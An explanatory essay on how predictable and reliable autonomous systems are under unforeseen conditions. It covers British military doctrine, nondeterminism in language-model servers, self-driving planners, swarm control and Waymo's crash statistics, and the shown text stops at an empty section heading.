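# Predictability and reliability of autonomous systems under unforeseen conditions

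## The claim that a system is predictable overall but not in each action

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses among courses of action based on a goal and what it perceives. Examples include a driverless taxi, a drone that plans its own search of a valley, and a software agent that works through a task on a computer. Because such a system chooses as it operates, nobody can list in advance everything it will do. The people who build, license or command it still need to know roughly how it will behave, and a good deal of engineering goes into finding out how much they can predict.

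The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), also known as Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2, stated that "the overall activity of an autonomous unmanned aircraft will be predictable", although "individual actions may not be". The publication was part of British military doctrine, the official guidance for commanders and their staffs, and the claim closed its definition of an autonomous system. It defined such a system as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Based on this understanding and its perception of its surroundings, the system takes suitable action to bring about a desired state. It can choose a course of action without depending on human oversight, though people may still oversee it.

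The same table defines an automated system as one that takes in sensor readings and follows predefined rules to an outcome. The ministry reasoned that anyone who knows the rules can predict the output. Under its definitions, then, automated systems are predictable in each action, while autonomous systems are predictable only overall. The ministry gave no reason for the claim about autonomous systems alongside the definition, either in 2017 or in the two earlier notes that contain the same sentence, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2010) and *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011).

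### A definition with nothing in it

In 2010 the UK Ministry of Defence set a very high bar for autonomy, expecting autonomous systems to be "in effect, self-aware", with a human level of situational understanding. Under the ministry's 2011 note, a machine that runs on very complex control rules still counts as automated, as long as someone can show that it follows rules and lacks that level of understanding. Six years later the ministry still held that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and were unlikely in the near future.

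The sentence about overall activity therefore described aircraft that did not exist, so it cannot have been based on observation. Every drone actually flying must have counted as automated, and so was predictable by definition, however many rules it ran on.

Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, criticised the definition for a different reason. In *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, it complained that a promise not to develop such futuristic machines left designers free to build simpler ones that choose targets by algorithm. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) reports that a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence wanted the definition brought into line with other countries'. It also reports that the ministry kept its definition in a 2018 concept note but allowed that autonomy may be more useful as a relative notion,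 a capability to accomplish a task. The claim is worth testing in this sense of autonomy, which, unlike the ministry's definition, covers machines that exist.

The ministry has since withdrawn the 2017 publication. Its replacement, the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Air Power* (2022), adopts NATO's definition, under which an autonomous system acts "within defined parameters" and follows an "optimal but potentially unpredictable course of action". The reassurance about overall activity is absent from that definition. What remains is a boundary, with no promise about what happens inside it. A few paragraphs on, the ministry gives "inherent unpredictability" as a reason why rational commanders are unlikely to want weapons with no human involvement. (The passage actually attributes this unpredictability to a "fully automated" system, which the definitions on the previous page would make predictable.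 It looks like a slip, but it shows how easily the two words change places.)

### Predictable to whom, and in what detail

Predictability is how well a particular observer, with particular information, can predict what a system will do. A claim that a system is predictable has a definite meaning only if it specifies the observer, the information, the level of detail and how far ahead the forecast reaches.

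The 2017 doctrine includes a case in which the same action is predictable to one person and unexpected to another. Most unmanned aircraft have a lost-link procedure, which they follow when the radio connection to the crew fails. The aircraft may circle or climb to try to regain the signal, fly back to base, or head for a safe area. These actions are highly predictable to the crew who loaded the procedure, but a sudden climb would surprise the pilot of a nearby aircraft who has never seen it.

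The person in charge of a system does not always have the best information about it. The UK Ministry of Defence warned its weapon reviewers that when an operator monitors an aircraft's automated controls instead of flying it directly, the aircraft may react rapidly to inputs it has generated itself, and the operator will be less aware of what it is doing from moment to moment. Under the ministry's definition, such an aircraft is automated and its output is predictable. An engineer with the rules and a record of every input could perhaps predict that output, but the operator on shift has neither.

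Four other properties tend to get mixed up with predictability, and each can part company with it.

A system is deterministic if its present state and input allow only one next step. Darryn Reid, in *Unpredictable Outcomes in Unstructured Environments*, a set of annotated slides for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, insists that deterministic systems can be unpredictable and non-deterministic ones predictable. A double pendulum, one rod swinging from the end of another, follows fixed laws, yet a difference in starting angle too small to measure soon changes where it goes. A delivery robot that picks at random between two streets of equal length is not deterministic, but its arrival time is easy to forecast. Reid's point is a problem for the ministry's definition of an automated system, because knowing the rules lets someone predict the output only if they also know the inputs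 and can work through the rules in time. Someone with the full source code of a steering program can't predict where it will steer at ten past four without knowing what its camera will see then.

Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require of it, for a stated time and under stated conditions. A stopped clock is perfectly predictable and quite unreliable. A strong chess program is the reverse: it will beat an amateur almost every time, and the amateur cannot say what it will play next. (If he could, he would not be losing.)

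Consistency is the degree to which repeated runs of the same task give the same result. If an unmarked button on a drinks machine always delivers tea, the machine is completely consistent, but a newcomer cannot predict the first cup. By the third cup he can, so predictability often comes from consistency. Consistency helps prediction only while the task stays the same.

Safety depends on whether a system causes more harm than anyone ought to accept. A landmine is unsafe even though it is predictable, and a foam toy can wander around a playroom at random and still be safe.

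A system can also have some of these four properties without the others. Bathroom scales that always read two kilograms heavy are consistent but unreliable, and a taxi that never leaves the depot is safe but useless. The practical danger is treating evidence for one property as evidence for another. Ten identical demonstrations on the same test track are evidence of consistency on that track, but they are much weaker evidence of reliability in the rain and little help in predicting what the vehicle will do at an unfamiliar junction.

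### Four levels, on one taxi ride

How much anyone can predict depends heavily on what they are trying to predict. Suppose a driverless taxi is carrying one passenger across a city in the evening, from a railway station to a hospital.

The most specific level of prediction is the single action. When a parked van blocks a self-driving car's path on a narrow street and a cyclist is coming the other way, the car can pull out or wait. Its choice may depend on the cyclist's speed, how well the cameras distinguish her from the headlights behind her, and what the software estimates she will do. A bystander could only guess what the car will do, and quite possibly so could the engineer who wrote the planning software.

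The next level up is the path through the task, which includes the streets the car takes, their order, and its stops and lane changes. Suppose the car can take either of two streets at each of three points, and traffic makes both equally likely. There are then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible routes, and a prediction of the route has a one in eight chance of being right.

The task's outcome is a coarser description than the route. If all eight routes end at the hospital door, an observer who could not predict the route can still predict the destination with confidence. The destination is easier to predict because all eight routes count as "arrived", not because the car behaves in a more orderly way.

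Finally, a system can be predictable in how often something happens across a fleet. Suppose, for illustration, that one trip in 200 ends with the car stopped at the kerb somewhere other than its destination, waiting for help. Over 10,000 trips, the company can expect about 50 of these stops and hire enough recovery crews to handle them, but it doesn't know in advance which trips will end this way.

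Prediction often gets easier at each higher level, but not always. The car will almost certainly stop at a red light, but a burst water main can make its arrival uncertain. A rate can also drift over months while each manoeuvre remains as easy to forecast as before. The levels require different information, and it takes further argument to show that a system predictable at one level is also predictable at another.

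The British sentence concerns "an autonomous unmanned aircraft", in the singular, so "overall activity" most naturally means the outcome of one aircraft's mission, perhaps including the broad shape of its path. Elsewhere, the 2017 publication describes a mission that fits this reading, in which an aircraft watches a given area for a particular type of target and reports to a supervisor when it finds one. The supervisor can expect the aircraft to stay in the area, search it and report without knowing where it will turn.

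Engineers who call a system predictable overall often mean that the statistics of a fleet are predictable, which is not what the doctrine claims. The ministry used such statistics in 2011, when it noted that manned and unmanned aircraft were being lost at similar rates per thousand flying hours. A planner can use that rate to order replacements, but a commander with one aircraft in the air learns very little from it about that aircraft. Even steady fleet statistics therefore cannot show that the doctrine as written is correct, and nobody can infer the fleet's rate from one mission that goes well.

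The ministry never spelled out why an aircraft would be predictable overall but not in each action, but its definition suggests a reason. If the aircraft acts to bring about a desired state, an observer who knows that state knows roughly how things will end up, whatever happens on the way. This is a reasonable argument, and people often apply it to each other. They expect a colleague who has promised to be at a meeting to be there, even if they don't know how she will travel. But the argument works only if the aircraft has understood the instruction as the commander meant it and can carry it out in the conditions it meets. The forecast that the aircraft will do what it was asked is therefore only as reliable as the aircraft. On this reading, the doctrine's claim of overall predictability assumes that the aircraft is reliable.

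### Assurance starts from a list

People most want autonomy where they cannot list in advance the conditions a machine will face. If they could, they might write a rule for each case and use an automated system instead. However, engineers usually gain confidence in a machine by first listing the conditions it will face, then specifying the right behaviour in each and checking the machine against that specification.

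Listing in advance what a system will have to deal with works well when the list is short. Phalanx, a defensive gun system that entered service in the 1980s, has automatic modes that fire only on incoming rockets, within what the UK Ministry of Defence calls "very limited parameters". Designers can describe fairly completely what such a mode will face. The ministry's legal reviews of new weapons rely on similar material, such as design specifications, statements of intended use and performance test results, all of which presuppose that somebody already knows how the weapon will be used.

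Reid argues that this approach fails in principle for real autonomy. He defines autonomy as the ability to cope with "unpredicted and unpredictable future states", which the list leaves out, and he holds that developers can never achieve it by adding more cases. By that standard, he counted "precisely zero" autonomous systems ready for operations. The ministry had also counted zero, but its criterion was whether machines understand intent rather than whether they can cope with the unexpected.

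Reid's "never" is stronger than what he shows. The slides sketch an argument from the mathematics of chaos and logical incompleteness, and they report no trial of any system. Reid also softens his conclusion considerably by conceding that, although no computer program can handle every unpredictable event, handling events that are merely unpredicted is possible and would be enough in practice. He is also writing about war, where an enemy tries to produce the case that is missing from the list. A taxi company can shorten the list by confining its car to specified streets and weather, but the car then works only in conditions that someone has already thought about.

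The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledged the difficulty thirty pages after the definition, under the heading of accountability. It observed that legal responsibility for a mission assumes a system will keep behaving predictably after it receives its orders, and that this becomes doubtful as systems grow more complex and operate for longer. Predictability, it wrote, is likely to be "inversely proportional to mission and environmental complexity". The ministry offered no data and no unit for either quantity, so this should not be read as a measured law, but it is hard to reconcile with a definition in which overall activity "will be" predictable. For long missions in complicated settings, the ministry's remedy was to have the responsible authority supervise throughout, over a two-way data link to any aircraft that carries weapons.

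## Why a single action is hard to predict

British doctrine conceded that an autonomous aircraft's individual actions may not be predictable, but it did not explain why. There are several reasons, and more information helps with only some of them. For example, someone guessing how a covered coin has landed lacks information that already exists, so a wrong guess comes from ignorance. Before the coin is tossed, there is no result to know, and a wrong guess comes from chance.

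Strictly speaking, the untossed coin may be a case of ignorance too. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport pointed out in *Buridan's Principle* (1984) that randomness in classical physics is only a lack of knowledge, because someone who knew the position and velocity of every atom could predict the tiniest vibration. Nobody has that knowledge, so it is more useful to call an action a matter of chance if nobody could have learned the deciding fact beforehand, and a matter of ignorance if somebody could have.

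### When two options score almost the same

Many self-driving cars choose a manoeuvre by scoring the alternatives. Li and Yang (2023) describe the general scheme in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*. Perception software turns sensor readings into an estimate of the surroundings, with a probability for each possibility. The planner uses those probabilities to calculate how good or bad each manoeuvre would be on average, then picks the best.

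Suppose a self-driving car detects a traffic cone somewhere on the road ahead. Its planner assigns a penalty of 10 to hitting the cone and a penalty of 5 to braking hard, wherever the cone is. If the probability that the cone is in the car's path is *p*, driving on has an expected penalty of 10*p*, so the car brakes when *p* is above 0.5. If the perception software estimates *p* at 0.49, the expected penalty is 4.9 and the car drives on. If a little glare on the lens moves the estimate to 0.51, the expected penalty is 5.1 and the car brakes hard, so the driver behind faces an emergency stop. A shift of the same size from 0.10 to 0.12 would not have changed the car's action. The action is therefore harder to predict when the two options have nearly equal expected penalties than when one is clearly better.

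Steering has the same weakness. *Trajectory Planning for Automated Driving using Target Funnels* (Bogenberger, Bürger and Nenchev, 2025) tested a simulated steering planner on road estimates that a prototype car had recorded on a test track. The estimated path of the road could shift considerably between planning steps half a second apart, and a planner that aimed for the single most likely line steered erratically. When the planner instead treated every position within a band as equally good, with a wider band where the estimate was less certain, the study's measure of steering effort fell by 56%.

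Designers can reduce this sensitivity, but they can't eliminate it while the car still has to choose between distinct options. Lamport considers a driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road, who must pass it on the left or the right. If the starting position can vary continuously, then whatever the time limit, some starting positions will leave the driver undecided past it. Lamport's principle is about how long a decision takes rather than how predictable it is, but the positions that cause the delay lie on the border between left and right, where a forecaster would also need the most exact measurements.

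Someone with the planner's code and the same sensor readings could compute the car's action, so the action is hard to predict because of missing information rather than chance. When the planner scores two actions almost equally, predicting its choice requires almost exact readings, which no one can have before the car's sensors record them.

### Deliberate randomness

Designers deliberately build randomness into some systems. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every candidate. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, distinguish two ways of using these probabilities. Greedy decoding, also called temperature zero, always takes the most probable token. Random sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so repeated runs can produce different attempts at the same problem. If a software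 agent samples "delete" with probability 0.6 and "archive" with probability 0.4, an observer who knows both figures can do no better than predict "delete" every time and be wrong, on average, in four runs out of ten.

Some motion planners also sample. A diffusion planner starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a path. That need not make a car swerve about: in three driving scenes that *ExecDiffuser* (2026) presents, the planned path kept the same general direction over five plans, half a second apart. (These are chosen excerpts, so they show only that steady behaviour is possible.)

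The draw is usually less random than it looks. A pseudo-random number generator is a fixed procedure that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence with no obvious pattern. Anyone who has the seed can compute the sequence and so predict the draw. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) fixed the seeds for 512 sampled answers to maths problems and reproduced every answer exactly when they ran them again alongside different requests, though they first had to modify the server for a reason unrelated to sampling. Without the seed, the draw is a matter of chance, and nobody can know the seed in advance if the machine takes it from physical noise at the moment of use.

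### Rounding and server load

At temperature zero, a language model always picks the most probable next token, so the same question should get the same answer every time. In practice it often doesn't, because computers round when they add, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result.

A computer stores most numbers to a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose it keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He shuffled eight numbers 10,000 times, added them up after each shuffle, and got 102 different totals.

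A language model does an enormous number of such sums for each token, and the order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. The server processes requests from many users together, in a batch, to use its chips efficiently. When the batch is large, each processing core can compute a whole sum. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits a sum among several cores and adds the partial totals at the end. The numbers for the same request can therefore be added in a different order at quiet and busy times, which makes its scores slightly different. If two candidate tokens were nearly tied, the model may now pick the other one, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

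He tested this with a large open model, Qwen3-235B. He prompted it 1,000 times, at temperature zero, with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When he switched to arithmetic routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

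People had usually attributed the changing order of addition to the timing of parallel threads, with the result from whichever thread finishes first added first. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, which He's post quotes and disputes. He ran one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data and got exactly the same result each time, although the chip was working in parallel throughout. A later control experiment by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, supports him. They compared 32,640 token choices that a small model made alone with the choices it made in a batch of 32. Batching changed 62 of them, and rerunning the model alone changed none.

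All 62 changes fell among the 1,405 choices where the top two scores were closest. As in the traffic cone example, a small disturbance changed a close choice, though here the disturbance was rounding rather than glare. A rate of 62 in 32,640 is only about 0.2%, but if every token had an independent 0.2% chance of changing, a 400-token answer would contain at least one change about 55% of the time, since 0.998^400 is about 0.45. Before retraining the model to reduce the effect, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of its answers to school maths problems differed in at least one place between the two batch sizes.

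A change in a model's wording often leaves its answer unchanged. Xin and colleagues gave 1,319 school maths problems to two models at three levels of server load. Load alone changed the wording on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other, but it changed the final answer on only 33 and 16, and each model's accuracy moved by no more than about 0.3 percentage points. Yuan and colleagues found much more variation in a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its accuracy on competition maths had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Much of the gap between the two results is probably because Yuan and colleagues varied more than the load, and because their model's long chains of reasoning gave small differences more room to grow.

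Whether this counts as chance depends on what the observer knows. The server as a whole is deterministic, because the same set of simultaneous requests produces the same outputs. Its operator could log the batch and reproduce any answer. But a user can't see the other users' requests, and even the operator can't know them before they arrive.

Engineers can also remove the dependence on load, but doing so slows the server. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which only one of eleven requests needed a repeatable answer, yet the server's output fell by 56% because all eleven had to go through the slower routines. Xin and colleagues have since reduced the slowdown to between 4% and 17% more time per token. The repeatable modes of two widely used server programs take 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token.

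### Inputs the observer cannot see

An autonomous system on a street works from sensor readings and its own record of what it has detected. These can differ from the actual street in ways that a person watching cannot see.

*ADPerf* (2025) traced one such case in self-driving software, on a road where a passenger would have noticed no change. The software fell behind and began to drop frames from its sensors. When an obstacle had gone undetected for more than a second, the tracking module deleted it. The obstacle reappeared in the next frame, but the module recorded it as a new object with no past positions, which made the software predict its movement badly. The predictions kept differing from the obstacle's actual position, so the car replanned repeatedly, which takes a lot of computing, and it froze.

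Timing is also a hidden input. *Simulation to Reality* (2025) notes that even deterministic vehicle software can behave nondeterministically when communication delays fluctuate or its parts run in a different order. Two test drives that look identical to an observer may differ by a few milliseconds in when a message reached the planner.

More information helps. A screen that displays the objects the car has detected would show the passenger that one had vanished, and an engineer with the logs can usually work out the rest. But an observer who sees the inputs still can't predict the action if she can't do the computation, as with the chess program's next move. The screen also shows only the present, so the passenger can use it to anticipate the next second or two but learns very little about what the car will do at the next junction.

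### A system that changes before it acts

A forecast of what a system will do may fail once the system changes. A passenger who has learned that a self-driving taxi always waits behind a stopped bus may find that it pulls out after the company installs new planning software. Smaller changes can matter too. He warns that a different chip or a different version of the underlying software library may give different numerical results. Xin and colleagues' server gives the same text under any load, but only while the model, hardware and settings stay the same. Retuning it for different traffic can change the order in which it adds numbers, and therefore the text it produces, even if the model is unchanged.

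A developer can check how a software update changes a car's behaviour before the car uses it, by running recorded drives through the old and new versions and listing every point where they differ. The developer could publish that list. A system that learns while it works is harder to predict. If a delivery robot adjusts its route preferences after each blocked pavement, its settings next month will depend on blockages it hasn't encountered yet, so even its developer can't look them up in advance.

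### The replay objection

An engineer might reply that this problem is overstated because software is deterministic, so its actions are predictable in principle and anyone can check this by replaying them.

Replaying the same events in the same order from the same starting state produces the same result, if each event leads from a given state to exactly one next state. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026) proves a version of this for systems of software agents by showing that two such replays are still in the same state after every event. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) makes the same requirement explicit for driving simulators, where a deterministic simulation repeats its result given the same history of states and of actions by all the actors. An investigator can meet these conditions for a past action if someone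 kept the log, but nobody can meet them when predicting a future action, because the events haven't happened yet. On a real road, those events include what cyclists and other road users will do.

Replaying a past run also takes some work. Huselius, Thane and Sundmark (2003), in *Availability Guarantee for Deterministic Replay Starting Points in Real-Time Systems*, explain that engineers must build recording into a system beforehand, and that the system may discard parts of the log while it is still running. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) cites earlier studies that found considerable nondeterminism in several commonly used simulators, although in theory a fixed seed and a deterministic physics engine guarantee the same run twice.

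Deterministic execution is still useful. When a car has braked for a cone that wasn't in its path, engineers want to reproduce the fault, change the software and check whether the fault is gone. If the system behaves differently on every run, a fault that doesn't reappear may have been fixed or may not have occurred that time. Determinism also helps auditors. *Efficient System-Enforced Deterministic Parallelism* (2010) describes an experimental operating system, Determinator, that enforces determinism on the programs it runs, partly so that malicious software in an ordinary application can't escape analysis by replay. With Xin and colleagues' server, an outsider who has the same set-up can rerun a request and check that the operator returned what the model produced.

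Replay can support limited forecasts. An engineer can alter one input in a recorded drive, run it again, and find that the car brakes at an estimate of 0.51 and drives on at 0.49. She can then predict how the car will respond to a given input, but not which inputs it will meet.

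## Why the total can still be predictable

An engineer who doesn't know which inputs a car will receive may still know roughly how its journeys will turn out. Three arguments can support such a forecast. Random variations tend to cancel when there are many of them. A system that keeps correcting towards a goal can reach it by many paths. If no permitted action can take a system past some limit, the result can't lie past it. These arguments rest on different premises, so it matters which one a claim of overall predictability relies on.

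### Averaging

The law of large numbers applies to repeated trials that are independent and follow the same probabilities. As the number of trials grows, the chance that their average differs from the expected value by more than any chosen margin shrinks towards zero. If a single result has a standard deviation of σ (roughly, its typical distance from the expected value), the average of *n* results has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*, so quadrupling the number of trials halves the typical error.

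As the number of events grows, the average result varies less, but the total varies more. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads has an expected value of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. In 10,000 tosses, the expected value is 5,000 and the standard deviation is 50. The standard deviation is ten times as large, but it has fallen from 5% to 0.5% of the number of tosses. When a taxi company expands its fleet, it can forecast its breakdown rate more closely, but the number of breakdowns per day varies more.

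The count of rare events that happen independently and at a steady rate follows a Poisson distribution, so a count with expected value *N* has a standard deviation of √*N*. The imaginary taxi company expects 50 stranded cars in 10,000 trips, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the number will fall between 36 and 64 about 95% of the time. Over 1,000 trips it expects 5, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 and a likely range of 1 to 9. The company can plan with the first forecast, but the second is nearly useless.

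The forecast's precision depends on the number of events, not the number of trips. If four crashes are expected in a million trips, the forecast is still four, give or take two. The √*N* rule also assumes that events are independent and occur at a steady rate. If a single software fault stops thirty cars at once, √*N* badly understates the spread.

### Correcting towards a goal

Averaging is little help with one aircraft on one mission, but even a single result can be predictable if the system corrects towards a goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, argued this in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, on the website Read the Sequences. He can't predict Garry Kasparov's chess moves. He would guess the same moves for Kasparov as for a weaker grandmaster, because he could only look for the best move himself, and he plays much worse than either of them. Yet he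 expects Kasparov to win, which is a real forecast because the game could also end in a draw or a loss.

His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will reach the airport without being able to predict each turn, if the friend wants to get him there, plans well enough to do it, and knows the city.

Whether skill is enough to make the result predictable depends on how difficult the task is. Kasparov's win is easy to predict against a weaker player but not against an equal, even though his goal and skill are the same in both games. An aircraft that reliably finds its target in clear weather may not be skilled enough to find it in fog. Evidence of skill also usually comes from a track record, so even a forecast about a single mission tends to rely on the results of many earlier ones.

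The forecast covers only what the goal includes. Someone who knows that the friend will reach the airport doesn't know whether he will run a red light on the way. A commander who can predict that an aircraft will find its target can't tell from this alone whose airspace it will cross, unless the goal includes staying out of other countries' airspace.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than humans. Even if the proof is sound, it doesn't refute the chess argument, which is only that we can predict who will win even though we can't predict the moves.

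A system may not need intelligence for its outcome to be predictable when its individual actions aren't. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that any control system behaves this way. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature months ahead, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The argument therefore also covers machines that the UK Ministry of Defence would have called automated.

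Correction can keep random disturbances from adding up. Suppose that each second a gust of wind pushes a drone sideways by a random distance with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If nothing corrects the drone's course, the pushes add up, and after 100 seconds its sideways position has a standard deviation of √100 = 10 metres. If the autopilot instead removes half of the current offset every second, the standard deviation settles at √(1/(1 − 0.25)), or about 1.15 metres, however long the flight lasts. The autopilot's movements are still as hard to predict as the gusts, because it is responding to them.

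The autopilot's correction works only while the motors are stronger than the wind and the drone's position sensor is accurate. If the sensor is wrong by 5 metres, the autopilot will hold the drone 5 metres off course just as steadily. Correction cancels out disturbances along the way, but not errors in the goal or the measurement.

### Limits on every action

Another reader in the LessWrong discussion objected that a pinball's path off the bumpers is very hard to calculate, yet everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole, and nobody thinks this makes gravity highly intelligent. The ball's destination is predictable because the table slopes, the sides are closed and there is only one way out, not because the ball has a goal or corrects its course.

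Limits can give the same kind of assurance about an autonomous system. If a delivery robot can't go faster than 6 kilometres an hour, then ten minutes from now it will be within 1 kilometre of where it is, however erratic its software. This forecast doesn't depend on the robot having a goal or skill, or on large numbers of independent events. But it is rather vague, since a circle of that radius covers about 3 square kilometres. It also fails if something other than the robot's own motor moves it, for example if someone steals it and drives it away in a van.

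The limit has to apply to the situation the system reaches, because limiting each step doesn't necessarily limit the total. Suppose a software agent may spend up to £20 on any one purchase. Enough purchases will still empty the account. If the bank instead refuses any purchase that would take the balance below £500, and the balance starts above that, purchases can't take it below £500, however many the agent makes.

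### Swarms that move at random

Engineers have designed robot swarms in which every robot moves at random and the overall pattern is still predictable. The method divides the area into cells and gives every robot the same table of probabilities. At each step, a robot looks up the cell it is in and draws its next cell from the probabilities listed there. A process like this, in which the chances for the next step depend only on the present state, is a Markov chain. A table for three cells in a row might look like this:

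| Robot is now in | Chance of going to A | Chance of going to B | Chance of going to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

This table has a stationary distribution, a set of shares that stays the same from one step to the next: 50% of the robots in A, 30% in B and 20% in C. With 1,000 robots, that means 500, 300 and 200. On the next step, on average, A keeps 350 of its robots and gains 150 from B, which makes 500. B keeps 90 and gains 150 from A and 60 from C, which makes 300. C keeps 140 and gains 60 from B, which makes 200. About 420 of the 1,000 robots change cells, but the expected number in each cell stays the same.

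The swarm also reaches this pattern from any starting point. If all 1,000 robots begin in C, the expected numbers in A, B and C are 0, 300 and 700 after one step, 150, 300 and 550 after two, and 480, 300 and 220 after ten. After twenty steps they are within one robot of the target. After the first step, the remaining gap shrinks by 30% with each step. But a single robot's position gets harder to predict the further ahead an observer looks. If she sees it in C, she knows it has a 70% chance of being there one step later, but knowing where it started barely helps her predict where it will be after twenty steps.

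The shares converge only if there is a route from every cell to every other, an assumption that *A Probabilistic Guidance Approach to Swarm-to-Swarm Engagement Problem* (2020) states explicitly, and if the robots don't cycle in lockstep. If every robot in A had to go to B and every robot in B had to go back to A, the two groups would swap places forever. Giving each robot a chance of staying put prevents this. Once each robot has the table, it needs no contact with the others, as the survey *Multi-Agent Algorithms for Collective Behavior* (2021) notes. Losing robots doesn't disturb the shares. If 100 of the 1,000 break down, the other 900 will settle at about 450, 270 and 180.

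Only the expected numbers converge exactly. With 1,000 independent robots, the number in A varies around 500 with a standard deviation of about 16, or 3%. With a million, it varies around 500,000 with a standard deviation of about 500, or 0.1%. With ten, the standard deviation is about 1.6 around an expected 5, or 32%, so the total is hard to predict.

In the best-known demonstration, Bandyopadhyay, Chung and Hadaegh (2014), in *Probabilistic and Distributed Control of a Large-Scale Swarm of Autonomous Agents*, simulated a million robots that arranged themselves into the shape of the Taj Mahal in a space of 100 × 100 × 70 cells. Each robot estimates how the swarm is currently distributed and recalculates its own probabilities of moving. As the shape fills in, each robot's chance of staying in its cell approaches 1, whereas robots using a fixed table of probabilities would keep changing cells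 after the shape was complete and waste fuel. The method combines averaging with correction, but it requires the robots to communicate, and the proof assumes that messages can get from any robot to any other. The team also flew real quadrotors using the method, but the evidence for a million robots comes from simulation.

A swarm can also settle predictably into the wrong pattern. Hindes, Stantchev and colleagues (2025), in *Target-density formation in swarms with stochastic sensing and dynamics*, modelled robots with unreliable sensors. Each robot compares the crowding in its own patch with that in one randomly chosen neighbouring patch, and moves if the neighbour seems to need robots more. In simulations over 3,600 patches with 10,000, 100,000 and a million robots, larger swarms more closely followed the equations for an infinitely large swarm. The equations also predict that the swarm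 will miss its target density when the sensors are poor. If the error in comparing two patches is half the average density, and the robots never collide, the formula for gently varying targets gives peaks and hollows only about 76% as pronounced as they should be.

Designers can also add limits. *Maximal Invariant Set Computation and Design for Markov Chains* (2019) presents a swarm that has to gather mostly in four cells without any cell ever holding more than 30% of the robots. For the paper's starting arrangement, checking the distribution at the start and after each of the first three steps is enough to establish that the limit holds at every later step. However, the limit applies to the expected share. If a cell's expected share is exactly 30%, then in a swarm of 1,000 the actual number is 300, give or take 14, and exceeds 300 nearly half the time. A cap that must never be broken has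 to constrain individual robots, for instance by stopping a robot from entering a full cell.

### Waymo's crash record

Driverless taxis provide the best real-world evidence on averaging. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, regardless of fault. The company's benchmark for human drivers in the same areas is 3.77.

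At 0.67 crashes per million miles, 271.3 million miles would produce about 182 crashes. If 0.67 is the true rate and the crashes are independent, the standard deviation is the square root of 182, or about 13. Another 271.3 million miles under the same conditions should then produce between about 156 and 208 crashes, 95% of the time. Human drivers at the benchmark rate would have had about 1,023 crashes over the same distance, a difference too large for chance to explain.

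A passenger on a five-mile trip can also predict that nobody will be hurt, and at this rate he will be right about 299,999 times in 300,000. His prediction is reliable because the rate is low, not because of averaging. The fleet's manager needs averaging because she wants to predict how many crashes there will be.

The record also allows a small test of whether past totals predict later ones. In June, Waymo (2026) reported 707 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, a reduction of 82%, over more than 220 million miles to the end of March. These figures imply about 155 crashes, or 0.70 per million miles. At that rate, the roughly 51 million miles driven from April to June should have added about 36 crashes, give or take 7 including the uncertainty in the rate. The actual increase was about 27, though rounding in the published percentages could move this by five either way. The forecast was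 too high, but chance could easily explain a difference of this size.

The headline percentage is a much weaker test because it is cumulative. In its June post, Waymo stressed that its results had stayed consistent as the service expanded, and the reduction was 82% in both that edition and the next, but four-fifths of the miles in the two editions are the same. If the crash rate had doubled from April to June, the cumulative reduction would still have been about 78%.

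Serious injuries are far harder to forecast. Waymo counts 55 fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than the benchmark, a reduction of 95%, so about 58 were expected and about three occurred. A count of three is compatible with an expected value anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, a fourteenfold range. Even 8.8 is far below 58, so the cars' true rate of serious crashes is almost certainly lower than the benchmark, but the reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The chance of at least one serious crash over the next 50 million miles is not far from even.

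With a count this small, reclassifying a single crash makes a difference. Waymo includes a crash in this category only if a police report confirms the severity, and it marks cases as unknown when it can't get the report by publication. It doesn't give a separate rate for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles to test one.

### How far the comparison with human drivers holds

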